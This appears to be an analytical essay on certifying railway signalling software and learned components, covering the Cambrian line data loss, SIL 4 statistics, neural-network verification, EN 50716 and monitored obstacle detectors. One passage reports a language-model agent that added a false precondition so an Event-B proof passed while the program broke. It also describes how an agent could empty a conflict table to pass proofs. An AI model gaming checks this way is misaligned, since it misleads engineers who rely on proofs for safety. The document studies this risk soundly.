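The loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line in Wales concerns another ground for trusting such software, the use of a second, independent check. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) describes the incident. The line has had ETCS without lineside signals since 2011. On the evening of 19 October 2017, the radio block centre restarted itself, as it did ten to twelve times a year when it could not resolve a situation. The restart erased the temporary speed restrictions from its memory. A separate computer for managing restrictions, called GEST, should have sent them again but did not, and four trains ran without them the next morning. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h to give people on the crossing enough time to see a train.

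The equipment was supposed to enforce speed limits at SIL 4, but GEST had been designed only to SIL 2. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on a human check to make up the difference. After every restart, signallers compared the restrictions on a screen with a printed list before they let trains run. This check depended on the screen showing what the radio block centre contained, but the same part of the GEST program both sent the restrictions and updated the screen. When that part stopped, probably because of a corrupted database, it no longer sent the restrictions. The screen still showed those from before the restart, all marked as active, so they matched the printed list.

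Under the safety requirements, the screen always had to agree with the radio block centre, but the two did not have to get their data by separate paths. Engineers in France wrote the specification, and a team in Spain wrote the program, probably without knowing that this independence mattered. The validation test assigned to the requirement for agreement did not test it. GEST also had no safety case of its own as a generic product, because the French railway for which Ansaldo was developing it had not asked for one. The independent assessor raised this as an issue in the most serious category, then closed it after receiving the French railway's review of a design that was still changing. Ansaldo later changed the radio block centre in France so that restrictions survive a restart, but did not do the same in Wales because it trusted the signallers' check.

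The case also shows how easily such a failure can be left out of the statistics. Three drivers passed through the affected area without reporting anything, and the fault was discovered only because a fourth reported it. Staff then deleted the database and overwrote the logs while restoring the service, so RAIB could not confirm the cause. The industry's standard form for reporting ETCS failures had a section for failure types that had been blank since 2008, because nobody had enough experience to fill it in. RAIB recommended that Network Rail, which runs the infrastructure, learn more systematically from failures of this kind. Stewart (2024) confirmed in *RAIB Report* that the regulator had closed that recommendation.

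### Before and after deployment

Even a complete record of failures would give a failure rate only in retrospect. When British Rail put the first SSI into service in 1985, the system had no operating hours. If the number of SSIs grew as Short assumed, they had run for a total of 3.7 million hours by 1990. With no accidents, that supports an upper limit of 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. By 2007 the limit would have been 4 × 10⁻⁸. If 750 systems keep running, the total will reach the 3 × 10⁸ hours needed for SIL 4 in about 2042, some 57 years after British Rail had to decide whether to use the first one.

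Suppliers can try to use an existing product's good service record to justify a new one. At Tsuen Wan, the new system used core software that already had a safety certificate, and consultants to EMSD found that decisions had relied on unfounded assumptions about its reliability. The assessor had pointed to many potentially unsafe anomalies found after certification. The third computer was also new, so service hours from other lines did not apply to it.

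A past record can still inform an assessor's belief that a new program is fault-free. In Bishop's model, SIL 4 allows a dangerous fault in only about one program in 3,700. The radio block centre at Frutigen and the train control software at Joo Koon both had such a fault. If suppliers worldwide have put a hundred different SIL 4 programs into service, these two cases mean that at least one program in fifty was faulty. The hundred is an invented figure, but hardly a low one, since Short counted perhaps a dozen types of interlocking in Europe. An assessor who knows nothing else about a new program should therefore put the probability that it is fault-free at no more than 0.98, and would then need about 750,000 failure-free hours, or eight and a half years on ten test units, to reach the SIL 4 limit.

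## Why a learned component has no specification to prove

After most of these failures, investigators could name the rule the software or its data had broken, such as that a signal's data must cover every detector on the route, or that a computer taking over must rebuild the conflict zones. If a camera-based detector overlooks a person on the track, investigators can say that it should have reported the person, but they cannot point to the step where the program went wrong. No engineer wrote down how to tell from an image whether it shows a person, so a prover has nothing to check the program against.

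### What a specification has to contain

A specification, in the sense that a proof needs, is a statement of which outputs are right for every input, in terms that the program can access. In symbols, it is a relation S between inputs x and outputs y, and a program f meets it if

S(x, f(x)) holds for every permitted input x.

In the toy interlocking, the lock operation takes the requested route and the set of locked routes and returns the new set. S is the condition that no two routes in the new set conflict. The computer stores the sets and the conflict table, so a tool can evaluate S for any single input, and a prover can reason about all inputs at once.

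The corresponding requirement for the detector is "report every person on the track". The detector's input is an array of numbers, one for each pixel. A greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels with 256 levels of brightness can take about 10^740,000 different values. The real obstacle to a proof is the lack of a formula that picks out the arrays that show a person, not the number of arrays. A British interlocking has roughly 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and proofs cover them all because short formulas describe the safe ones. Nobody has such a formula for the detector, because the requirement describes the scene in front of the camera and the program has only the image.

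Let w be a scene and c(w) the image that the camera makes of it. The requirement then becomes

if w contains a person on the track, then f(c(w)) = alarm, for every scene w.

To prove this, engineers would need a mathematical description of every scene that can occur, and of how light, weather and the lens turn each scene into pixels. *Generate and Verify* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) uses almost the same example, and concludes that it is impossible to state mathematically that a network classifies pedestrians correctly in a form that verification tools could use.

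One could instead define the right answer as the one a careful person would give on seeing the image. This gives an answer for each image somebody has looked at, but no rule for the others. People also disagree about images such as a grey shape 400 metres away in drizzle. Different scenes can also produce the same image, such as a mast alone and a mast with a person hidden behind it.

Interlockings depend on the physical world too, but their specification starts from a report such as "section occupied". Hardware engineers deal separately with the link between the train and the report. A person detector's whole task is to work out from the physical scene whether a person is there.

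### Three uses of AI in signalling

"AI in signalling" can mean at least three things, and only one of them lacks a specification.

| What the AI supplies | Example | What a tool can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| A network that approximates a known function | Permitted speed at a given distance from the stopping point | The braking formula |
| A network that interprets sensor data | Detector for people on the track | Labelled examples only |
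| Ordinary code, rules or proofs written by a language model | A B model of an interlocking | The same specification as for a human author |

### A network with a formula behind it

Suppose a train brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. Ignoring gradients and reaction time, it needs v² metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. At d metres from the stopping point, the highest safe speed is therefore √d. Engineers train a small network to reproduce this curve, and the training yields

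N(d) = 6 + 0.04 × d − 0.0125 × max(0, d − 240)

The max is typical, since many networks consist of units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The specification is N(d) ≤ √d for every distance d from 100 to 400 metres.

A tester who tries 100, 200, 300 and 400 metres finds no mistake, because the network gives 10, 14, 17.25 and 20 metres per second and the safe speeds are 10, 14.14, 17.32 and 20. A verification tool checks whole intervals. Both the network's output and the safe speed rise with distance, so the output is highest at the far end of an interval and the safe speed is lowest at the near end. If the highest output does not exceed the lowest safe speed, the specification holds for every distance in the interval.

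| Distance (m) | Highest output (m/s) | Lowest safe speed (m/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 to 155 | 12.20 | 12.25 | Proved |
| 200 to 205 | 14.20 | 14.14 | Undecided, so the tool splits the interval |
| 200 to 202 | 14.08 | 14.14 | Proved |
| 235 to 245 | 15.74 | 15.33 | Undecided, so the tool splits the interval |
| 240 | 15.60 | 15.49 | Mistake found |

At 240 metres, a train obeying the network would run 3.4 metres past the stopping point.

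Tools for larger networks calculate tighter bounds, but many also work by bounding and splitting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between such tools. One of its standard tasks consists of 45 collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

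Proof can therefore cover a learned component of this kind, but many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while the computer rounds. Ladner and colleagues warn that the verdict on a case very close to the limit can depend on details of the rounding. A supplier could avoid the problem by computing the braking formula directly, which takes little processing, so there is little reason to use a network for this job.

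### Code and proofs written by a language model

A proof is equally valid whoever wrote the program. If a language model writes a B model and a prover verifies every proof obligation, the result is as good as one written by a person, as long as the specification is right and the prover is sound.

In *Event-B Agent*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system in which GPT-5 turns plain-language requirements into an Event-B model, then repairs the model when a tool reports a problem. They tried it on 27 systems, including textbook examples by Abrial, with an average of 182 proof obligations each. The provers confirmed 97.9% of the obligations. The finished models fulfilled 93.8% of the requirements, where a requirement counts as fulfilled if the model contains it and the provers confirmed everything connected with it. With automatic provers but no repair, GPT-5 reached only 69%. Building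 a model took 74 minutes on average.

About four proof obligations per system remained unproved. A SIL 4 project would have to prove them all, as Matra did on Météor. The experiment used the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so current models would probably do better.

A high proof rate can mislead, however. *Formal Model Construction Guided by Model-Based Proof Sketches* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, uses the same 27 systems and also measures how well each generated model reproduced the behaviour of a correct reference model. Event-B Agent fulfilled 94% of the requirements but scored 49% on behaviour, while a simple agent without proof feedback fulfilled 78% and scored 63%.

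In one failure, a sorting program had to find the smallest remaining element and move it to the front. The provers could not confirm one step, so the agent added a condition that the smallest element must already be at the front. The proof then succeeded, but the program got stuck on lists that needed sorting. The group's newer method organises the model as a tree of cases and checks that no case is missing. It scored 70% on behaviour and fulfilled 90% of the requirements.

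An agent could do the same at the junction by allowing a route to be locked only when no other route is locked. The proof of the invariant would become trivial, and the north and yard routes could never be in use together, which would be inconvenient but safe. It would be dangerous if the agent could also edit the conflict table, because the proof also succeeds with an empty table. A supplier therefore has to prevent the agent from changing the specification, or have people review every change to it.

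CLEARSY uses a language model with such checks in place. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* describes how Anthropic's Claude drafted 82 rules in the B language for checking trackside data. One rule, for example, requires balises (transponders between the rails) in the same group to be at least five metres apart. A solver applies the rules, and engineers review them. In a first trial, CLEARSY applied 42 rules to data with planted errors. Seven rules reported violations, all of them planted. Another 28 passed, and the remaining seven had no data to check.

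The solver, the simulator and the reviewers also caught wrong drafts. Some confused a position along one piece of track with a position on the whole network. One test scenario looked well formed but would not load in the simulator. CLEARSY says that bad data could still get through if nobody has written the rule that would catch it, or if a wrong rule passes review. Of the 147 rules that CLEARSY extracted from the European specifications, 43 can be checked against the track data alone, and Claude had drafted 22 of these. CLEARSY has not yet published how many drafts the reviewers rejected.

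When the author is untrusted, more depends on the checker. *Encoding Event-B Proof Rules in Prolog* (2026) presents a prover for Event-B that can double-check proofs from the usual tool, much as RATP's second prover did for Atelier B. Separating roles also matters more, because one language model could write the requirements, the code and the tests.

### What neural-network verification proves about images

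Verification tools can also prove statements about networks that interpret images. Such a statement typically starts from one photograph. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by engineers at the signalling supplier Alstom, write it as

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ smaller than c,

where x is the photograph, f the network and c the limit on the change. In practice, this could mean that every pixel may become slightly lighter or darker without altering the result. Researchers call this property local robustness. It is worth having, because an attacker can sometimes change a network's answer by altering pixels so slightly that people do not notice.

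A locally robust network can still be wrong. A network that outputs "no person" for every image satisfies the formula for every photograph and every c. If a detector misses the person in photograph x, a proof of robustness at x shows that it also misses the person in every neighbouring image.

The neighbourhood is also too small to cover ordinary movement on a railway. If the person takes one step, the pixels along the edge of a dark coat change from dark to bright, which is far more than c usually allows, so the proof does not cover the same person a second later. Serrano and colleagues therefore hold that local robustness does not show which images in general the network will handle correctly.

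*Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) still described the field as mainly limited to such invariance properties. The 2026 competition was much broader, with 13 tools, 553 networks and 3,618 problems. Some problems concern controllers and power grids, where engineers can write a formula for acceptable outputs. The table shows five of the tasks, and its last column gives the average time limit per problem.

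| Task | Inputs | Largest network (parameters) | Problems | Time limit per problem, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Traffic signs | up to 12,000 | 1.7 million | 45 | 8 minutes |
| Everyday objects (Tiny ImageNet) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 2 minutes |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 6 | 1 hour |
| Image classification (VGGNet16) | 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes |

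The Collins Aerospace task has about as many inputs as a 640 by 640 pixel colour image, and it contains only six problems. Even if the tools solved every problem of this size, the results would apply to just a few photographs and images close to them.

The tools would also need scrutiny before a supplier could cite them in a safety case. The competition's organisers give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. SobolBox bases its "proved" verdicts on samples, and its developer calls those verdicts unsound. Researchers at Stony Brook University created vibecheck, which came second, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. Under EN 50716 it would be a T2 tool, subject to the usual requirements for that class, whoever wrote the code.

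### Learned substitutes for a specification

Since nobody can write the formula, some researchers train a network to take its place. Serrano and colleagues worked on a network that estimates a vehicle's distance from a lane marking. In their first experiment, they described the scene with two numbers, the vehicle's distance and its angle. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce the camera image for each pair of numbers. Joining the two networks gives a program that takes the pair as input and estimates the distance. Its specification is easy to write. The estimate must be within 25 centimetres of the input distance.

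The range of distances and angles is divided into 400 cells. For each cell, the tool either proves the statement for all the infinitely many pairs in it, finds a pair for which the estimate is wrong, or leaves the question open. This improves on local robustness because the proof concerns the actual task.

However, the proof holds only for images that the generator can produce. The generator learned from 10,000 simulated images and produces black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. A real camera would also record shadows, puddles and leaves, and the proof does not cover markings that look different from the generator's. For people on a track, the list of numbers would have to describe posture, clothing, luggage, weather, light and much else. Engineers would then need evidence that the generator reproduces everything that can occur, and that evidence would again be statistical.

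The approach is still in use. One task in the 2026 competition starts from a generator that produces images of a vehicle at a given distance ahead. The largest network in the task has 68 million parameters, but there are only five inputs, so the search is far easier than one over pixels.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a trained recogniser in place of a formula. In its example, network f steers a car, and engineers train another network, g, to recognise stop signs. They can then state that f must slow the car whenever g recognises a stop sign, and a tool can check this for all images. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues used a related idea for an Audi network that calculates where the car should drive next. They trained an additional component to recognise the input condition that they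 could not write as a formula.

Such a proof shows that the two networks are consistent. If g does not recognise a stop sign covered in snow, the proof does not cover that sign, and f may drive past it without violating the proven property. The paper on stop signs therefore calls it crucial to train g on different data from f. It also suggests that regulators could one day supply reference networks. An assessor would then have to ask how often the reference network is wrong, although the proof was supposed to answer that question.

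Another substitute for a specification is the data set itself. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine et al., 2020), partly written by engineers from the French railway company SNCF, discusses a camera system that recognises the state of a light signal. The possible answers are few and well defined, but no formula derives them from the pixels. Picard and colleagues write that in such cases the data set may be part or all of the specification, because pairs of images and right answers are the only available description of the task.

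A data set is an incomplete specification. A set of 100,000 labelled images, for example, defines the correct output only for those images. A program that memorised the 100,000 answers and output "green" for any other image would satisfy it.

Picard and colleagues contrast image datasets with ordinary application data, for which completeness has a simple meaning, such as "all track signals in this area", that an engineer can check by walking the line. For images, a statistical criterion has to replace completeness, and the sample has to represent the conditions in service. They sensibly recommend, for example, that engineers not put images from the same video into both the training and the test data, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the test result would look too good. But at SIL 4, the sample would have to match the conditions in service as closely as an operating record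 would, and nobody can show that it does.

### Traceability, coverage and review

A missing specification also weakens the other grounds for accepting signalling software, such as traceability. Suppose a detector is required to report people lying down. In a conventional program, an engineer could point to the function that handles this case. In a network, the behaviour arises from millions of parameters that training adjusted together, and none of them is specific to that requirement. The supplier can trace the requirements for the training program and for the software that runs the network, because engineers write both in the usual way, but cannot do the same for what the network has learned.

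High code coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network but gives an assessor almost no information. The network processes each image with a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, so a single image can execute every line of the program. Each unit that replaces negative numbers with zero has two branches, and a modest number of images will probably exercise most of them. A detector could therefore reach nearly full statement and branch coverage on a day's recordings that contain no people.

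EN 50716 also accepts path coverage, which counts the combinations of branches. A network with only 1,000 such units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰¹, so no test campaign would cover a noticeable share of them. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report giving guidance on AI in safety systems, also treats code coverage as inapplicable.

Reviewers have the same difficulty, because nobody can find a missing posture by reading a list of parameters, whereas a competent reader of the junction's lock operation notices a missing check. Some tools mark the pixels that most influenced a result. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues show an example in which a network recognised a train mainly by its bogie, the frame that carries the wheels. They caution that such explanations may not match the network's actual reasoning. For safety work, they currently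 trust only models that people can read directly, such as decision trees and linear formulas, which are usually far too simple for camera images.

One ground for justifying SIL 4 software does carry over to learned components. A coded processor could in principle check that the computer does the trained network's arithmetic correctly, but the computer would still reproduce any mistake the network had learned.

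### Two networks, similar mistakes

A supplier might install two networks and raise the alarm if either reports a person. The pair misses someone only if both networks do, so its value depends on how often their mistakes coincide. Eckhardt and Lee argued that programs fail together because some cases are harder than others. Their argument does not depend on how the programs were made, so it also applies to networks.

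Similar training data would make the problem worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that one person in a hundred appears in a posture or clothing missing from both training sets. Each network overlooks half of these people, independently of the other, and one in 200 of everyone else. Each network alone then overlooks about one person in a hundred.

| How the networks fail | People whom both overlook |
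|---|---|
| Independently over all cases | 1 in 10,000 |
| With the same gap in their training data | 25 in 10,000 |

The second network still helps, since the pair misses a quarter as many people as one network alone. But the supplier cannot multiply the two miss rates, and nearly all the remaining misses come from the shared gap.

The programmers in the Knight and Leveson experiment at least started from a specification that somebody had already corrected. Two networks may share labelling errors as well as gaps in their training data. If the same people labelled all the images and regularly took a crouching figure for a bush, both networks would learn the mistake, and it would count as correct in testing. The camera system that Picard and colleagues describe has two redundant channels for safety, but if both ran the same trained network, they would share every learned mistake.

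An assessor would need to know how often the supplier's own two networks fail on the same images, measured on data not used to train either one. This measurement can show that the networks are dependent, but it cannot confirm independence at SIL 4, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave for conventional programs.

### EN 50716 and its draft amendment

CENELEC grades machine learning as not recommended (NR) for software architecture at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and gives no recommendation for Basic Integrity. No approved combination of techniques includes it, so an assessor may refuse a supplier's justification for using it.

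Annex C.3 gives four challenges as the reasons and says that nobody can yet be confident of solving them with existing techniques or those under development. The right-hand column applies the challenges to the detector.

| Challenge in Annex C.3 | For a detector of people on the track |
|---|---|
| Training data must be sufficiently complete and accurate | A situation missing from the data, such as a person carrying a ladder, has to be unlikely enough in service |
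| Engineers cannot analyse the structure of the trained software | They do not know what their tests have covered and cannot make up for it with static analysis |
| Validation must show that the network has learned the correct function | It may have learned to recognise high-visibility jackets, which most people in the training images wore |
| Small changes to an image can alter the result, because the network relies on correlations and not on causes | Dirt on the lens or a deliberate pattern could hide a person |

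According to the annex, machine learning is useful where truth tables and Boolean logic cannot fully express the requirements. A B proof of the task is impossible in those same cases. Railways would want a learned component mainly for tasks that nobody can specify, so they could not justify it by proof, the strongest of the existing grounds.

The grade is broader than this reasoning requires. It also applies to the braking-curve network, although a tool can check that network at every distance and validate it against a formula. An exception for networks with a complete specification would be reasonable, but few suppliers are likely to need one.

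The 2026 draft amendment leaves the grade unchanged. CENELEC would add a sentence stating that the table applies to the architecture of functions that run in service, and not directly to support tools or to the production of source code and application data. A supplier could then use a language model to write code without coming under the NR grade, but the code would still have to meet all the usual requirements. The draft also notes that AI can be part of tools in any of the three classes. For cloud-based tools whose models keep changing, it asks suppliers to record versions and consider keeping local copies, so they can reproduce a result years later.

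The four challenges remain, with minor changes in wording. CENELEC would delete a sentence saying that only industries without rigorous software verification have so far integrated AI into their products and processes. CENELEC says it is not relaxing the rules because there are no mature, widely accepted standards for verifying AI in safety-critical fields. The consultation closed on 26 June 2026, and publication is planned for 25 April 2027. Until then, the 2023 text applies unchanged.

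Industry practice is consistent with the standard. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that railways use AI only for functions that are not safety-critical, such as predicting when track circuits and point machines will need maintenance. Railways do not currently use it to detect obstacles on the rails, where a mistake could kill people.

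## What the signalling precedent implies for learned components

Trains already run without drivers where barriers keep people and objects off the track. According to *Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr* (2025), an article on sensors that detect collisions, more than 80 metro lines in 48 cities have fully automatic trains. On an open main line the driver watches the track, and a supplier who wants to replace the driver needs a component that can do this. The history of signalling software gives one argument for accepting such a component and one against.

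### Two arguments from the same history

The parity argument favours acceptance:

- Railways accepted SIL 4 signalling software although nobody had demonstrated its failure rate.
- They were right to accept it.
- Rigorous development justified their decision.
- A supplier can develop a learned component just as rigorously.
- Railways may therefore accept a learned component without a demonstrated failure rate.

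The burden argument uses much the same facts to reach the opposite conclusion:

- The grounds for accepting software without statistics depend on a specification.
- Perception, such as finding people in an image, has no specification.
- For perception, only statistics remain.
- Statistics cannot show a rate of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.
- Railways therefore cannot accept a learned component for perception at SIL 4 if nothing else prevents the accident.

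### Whether equal rigour is worth as much

The parity argument is right that nobody demonstrated the rate. It is also right that railways decided well, but only in the sense that the decision was reasonable at the time and turned out well. Accidents caused by signalling software have been very rare, but the known unsafe failures of British interlockings suggest a rate somewhat above the SIL 4 limit, so the software may not have met its target.

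Rigorous development is a weaker reason to accept a learned component than to accept signalling software. Without a specification, reviewers have little to compare a trained network with. They can confirm that two people labelled every image and that the training records are complete, but not that the network will recognise everyone on the track. Even if the supplier spends as many hours on the network as on an interlocking, those hours will remove fewer mistakes.

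The difference also affects how much a failure-free test can show. An assessor who strongly believes that an interlocking program is fault-free can reach the SIL 4 limit with a feasible test, but nobody can hold that belief about a detector. If the assessor assigns zero probability to the detector being fault-free, the worst-case calculation gives no guarantee, however many hours the detector runs without failure.

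A defender of parity can reply that "fault-free" is the wrong standard for this task, because railways have always relied on drivers to watch the track, and a driver's eyesight and judgement have no specification either. This is a good reply, but it changes the claim, because it supports accepting a detector that sometimes misses things and therefore a target well short of SIL 4.

### Counting encounters instead of hours

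The burden argument is mostly right about specifications, although a coded processor and a second detector work without a specification. The claim that perception has no specification also has exceptions, since on a known line a map can show where every signal stands, which is part of a specification for a signal detector.

The claim about statistics is wrong as it stands, because it counts hours. A detector can miss an obstacle only when there is one, so

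dangerous failures per hour = encounters per hour × probability of missing an obstacle.

Suppose a train meets a dangerous obstacle once a year, or every 8,766 hours. The SIL 4 limit then allows the detector to miss one obstacle in about 11,400. Showing this at 99% confidence takes about 52,500 encounters without a miss. One train would need about 52,500 years to encounter that many obstacles, but a supplier could stage or record the encounters.

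However, the recordings have to match what happens in service. If they lack a kind of scene that accounts for one encounter in a thousand, and the detector fails on it, the true miss rate is at least eleven times the limit. Nobody can list the scenes on an open railway that completely. The conclusion of the burden argument therefore still holds for SIL 4, but the obstacle is matching the test to service rather than the length of the test.

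The same gap matters much less when the target is more modest. If the detector may miss one obstacle in a hundred, a missing scene that accounts for one in a thousand uses up a tenth of the allowance. Accuracy is not directly comparable with a SIL, because accuracy is the share of answers that are right and a SIL limits dangerous failures per hour. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare the two when they object that AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80% to 99%, far short of the SIL rates. If the detector encounters one obstacle a year, a miss rate of 1% is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, at the strict end of SIL 1.

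### A probabilistic detector in a conventional train

One compromise is to keep the learned part small. Jan Peleska of the University of Bremen and his colleagues split a driverless train's control system in two. Engineers use the usual railway standards to specify and certify how the train reacts to a reported obstacle and how it switches between autonomous and degraded operation. For the learned obstacle detector, they use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, and calculate a failure rate.

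Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, did the calculation for unstaffed freight trains with a top speed of 120 km/h. They use a target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the limit for SIL 3, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

Their detector has three modules, each with two cameras. One camera feeds a neural network and the other a conventional image-processing program. A module reports an obstacle if either of these channels detects one, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. An obstacle therefore goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it or the voting electronics fail. The possibility of a voting failure hardly affects the result.

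| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One channel misses an obstacle | Assumed, in line with published results | 0.04 |
| Both channels of a module miss it | 0.04² | 0.0016 |
| All three modules miss it | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Dangerous failures per hour, with two obstacles or degraded images a day | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 2/24 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The result is almost 300 times better than the target. A single module would be far too unreliable. Gleirscher and colleagues put its failure rate at 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, although their own formula gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

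This approach reverses the usual treatment of software by giving the learned component a figure. In the junction's budget, only the hardware has one. The conventional software here still has none because the engineers develop it to SIL 4. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that EN 50129 accepts redundancy only against random hardware faults, so it offers no basis for multiplying the miss rates of trained networks. This is one reason they need the American standard.

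One proposed test of a network's miss rate is based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get every type of coupon at least once. For six equally likely types, such as the faces of a die, the average is 14.7 draws. In the test, the coupons are images of obstacles, and the types are groups of images that the network recognises in a similar way. Testers draw images until every group has come up. They then suppose there is one more group, which the network does not recognise, and keep drawing until an image from that group would almost certainly have appeared.

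Gleirscher and colleagues expect this to be more practical than counting misses. But testers need about 3/s random images to be 95% confident of finding a group that makes up a share s of all obstacles, the same number as ordinary testing needs. The grouping is still useful because it shows testers which kinds of obstacle they have covered.

The main weakness is the multiplication, which assumes that the six channels fail independently. Gleirscher and colleagues simply assume independence between the three modules. For the two channels within a module, they propose a statistical test of whether the network and the conventional program rely on the same pixels. But two detectors can use different pixels and still both miss a person in dark clothing at dusk. Two good detectors might also fail the test, because both should rely on the pixels that show the person.

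To meet the target failure rate with two encounters a day, the six channels must be independent enough that they all miss the same obstacle no more than once in 830,000 encounters. If this happened once in a thousand, the rate would be more than 800 times too high. Gleirscher and colleagues account for fog and snow by having the train stop when the cameras recognise them. They also suggest adding radar and laser scanners, which would probably increase independence more than further cameras would.

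Two encounters a day is probably very pessimistic. With one a year, the target would allow a joint miss in about one encounter in 1,100. About 3,400 test encounters with no joint miss would support that at 95% confidence, with no need to assume that the modules fail independently. Measuring how often trains meet obstacles could therefore be more useful than adding a third module.

Gleirscher and colleagues count missed obstacles but not false alarms. Each of the six channels can stop the train by itself. If each raised one false alarm in 100 hours (an invented figure), the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours, and on a busy line each stop would also delay the trains behind.

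### What a monitor can check

Another compromise puts a safety monitor, similar to the second channel of the Elektra interlocking, around the learned component. The monitor can be designed without understanding how the component works, but it has to detect an unsafe action when the component attempts one.

In *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025) analysed automatic driving for the European research programme Europe's Rail. They treat train protection as an independent barrier that keeps the train from overspeeding, whatever the driving software commands. A learned driving program could work behind the same barrier, but its own quality would still matter. Foreste and colleagues could not confirm the designers' assumption that Basic Integrity is enough for the automatic driving functions, and they warn that the design may have to change.

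A monitor can also check what a camera system reports. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) describes one for a locomotive in a shunting yard, based on a case study by Thales. When the learned component reports a sign beside the track, the monitor checks the report, which gives strong confidence that the sign is real. The monitor does not help with signs the component misses, so the project has to cover those with a thorough description of the surroundings and systematic test cases.

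*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) combines a learned signal detector with a map and a formal B model of the train's movements. If the detector finds no signal where the map shows one, the model stops the train in front of the signal. In simulations without the map or the certificate checker, which verifies the detector's reports, every run was safe because the detector kept reporting stop signals that did not exist, so the train hardly moved. With the map, only 63% to 83% of the runs were safe, depending on the variant, partly because the detector still missed signals where the map check did not apply.

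A map cannot show where people will be. When a detector misses a person, it reports nothing, so a monitor has no report to check. To catch the mistake, the monitor would have to find the person itself, which would make it a second detector that also lacks a specification.

Engineers could instead let the train continue only while a sensor confirms that the track is clear, much as the interlocking clears a signal only after its track detectors show that the line is clear. For example, a laser scanner would have to see both rails for the train's full stopping distance, which is about 1,100 metres at 120 km/h with braking at 0.5 metres per second squared. Curves, snow and tall grass would keep stopping the train, and a person standing beside the rails could still step in front of it. The idea is much more practical at walking pace on a fenced siding.

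Siemens Mobility has made a related choice in AutomatedTrain, a research project on driverless trips to and from the sidings. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß) reports that the project's obstacle detection uses no AI.

### A new process: safe.trAIn

Meller and colleagues report on an earlier project, safe.trAIn, which directly addressed the parity argument by trying to define what rigorous development means for a learned component. From January 2022 to March 2025, its 16 partners worked on a safety case for a driverless regional train that detects people and large obstacles on the track. The partners included Siemens, universities, standards bodies and three of the TÜV organisations that assess railway equipment in Germany.

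The partners reviewed more than 80 standards and drafts. For most of them, they found too little experience to say how a supplier should apply them at a particular SIL. They therefore kept EN 50129's safety case structure and added their own material on machine learning.

They also drew up a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", or ways a learned component can go wrong. For each, the supplier has to set testable requirements and produce evidence that it has met them. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) works through three of the most critical for the driverless train: wrong labels, problems with synthetic data and lack of robustness. For wrong labels, the project combined manual inspection with automatic checks and measured how label quality affects the network.

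The safety case has five parts, which Meller and colleagues call pillars. The development process has to address every concern on the list. Different sensors and algorithms, some without AI, have to compensate for each other's failures. Engineers have to show that the network gives the right answers for the right reasons. Tests use recordings and simulations, including staged encounters with dummies on a railway site in Berlin. Finally, monitors check during operation whether the train has left the conditions the engineers designed the system for.

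Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, expect suppliers to retrain the network throughout its life, for example because the surroundings change or operation reveals an anomaly. Before controlling a train, each new version would go through simulation, tests on the real hardware and a period in which it only observes. An independent assessor would then examine it. Littlewood's rule that a repaired program is a new program applies fully here, because retraining can change the network's response to any image. Engineers can restart testing with little effort by reusing stored scenes, but they need new scenes if they have trained the network on the ones it missed.

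Röhrig (2025), one of the assessors, writes in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, the final report of TÜV Rheinland's part in the project, that first tests showed that detection performance was insufficient for the intended use. He found the safety case unconvincing in many respects, including the choice of acceptance thresholds and the size and representativeness of the tests. How people interpreted the heat maps that mark influential pixels depended heavily on the viewer. The project had not examined the training tools, many of which belong in the strictest tool class, T3. It had considered different sensor and algorithm paths but had not implemented them.

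Meller and colleagues present the results more favourably. They describe the different paths as part of the architecture and report that the assessors found the overall approach plausible. The two accounts are compatible if one considers the plan separately from the prototype. Röhrig also finds the method promising if a supplier applies it more fully and precisely. The assessor's view of the prototype deserves more weight because the supplier was reporting on its own work.

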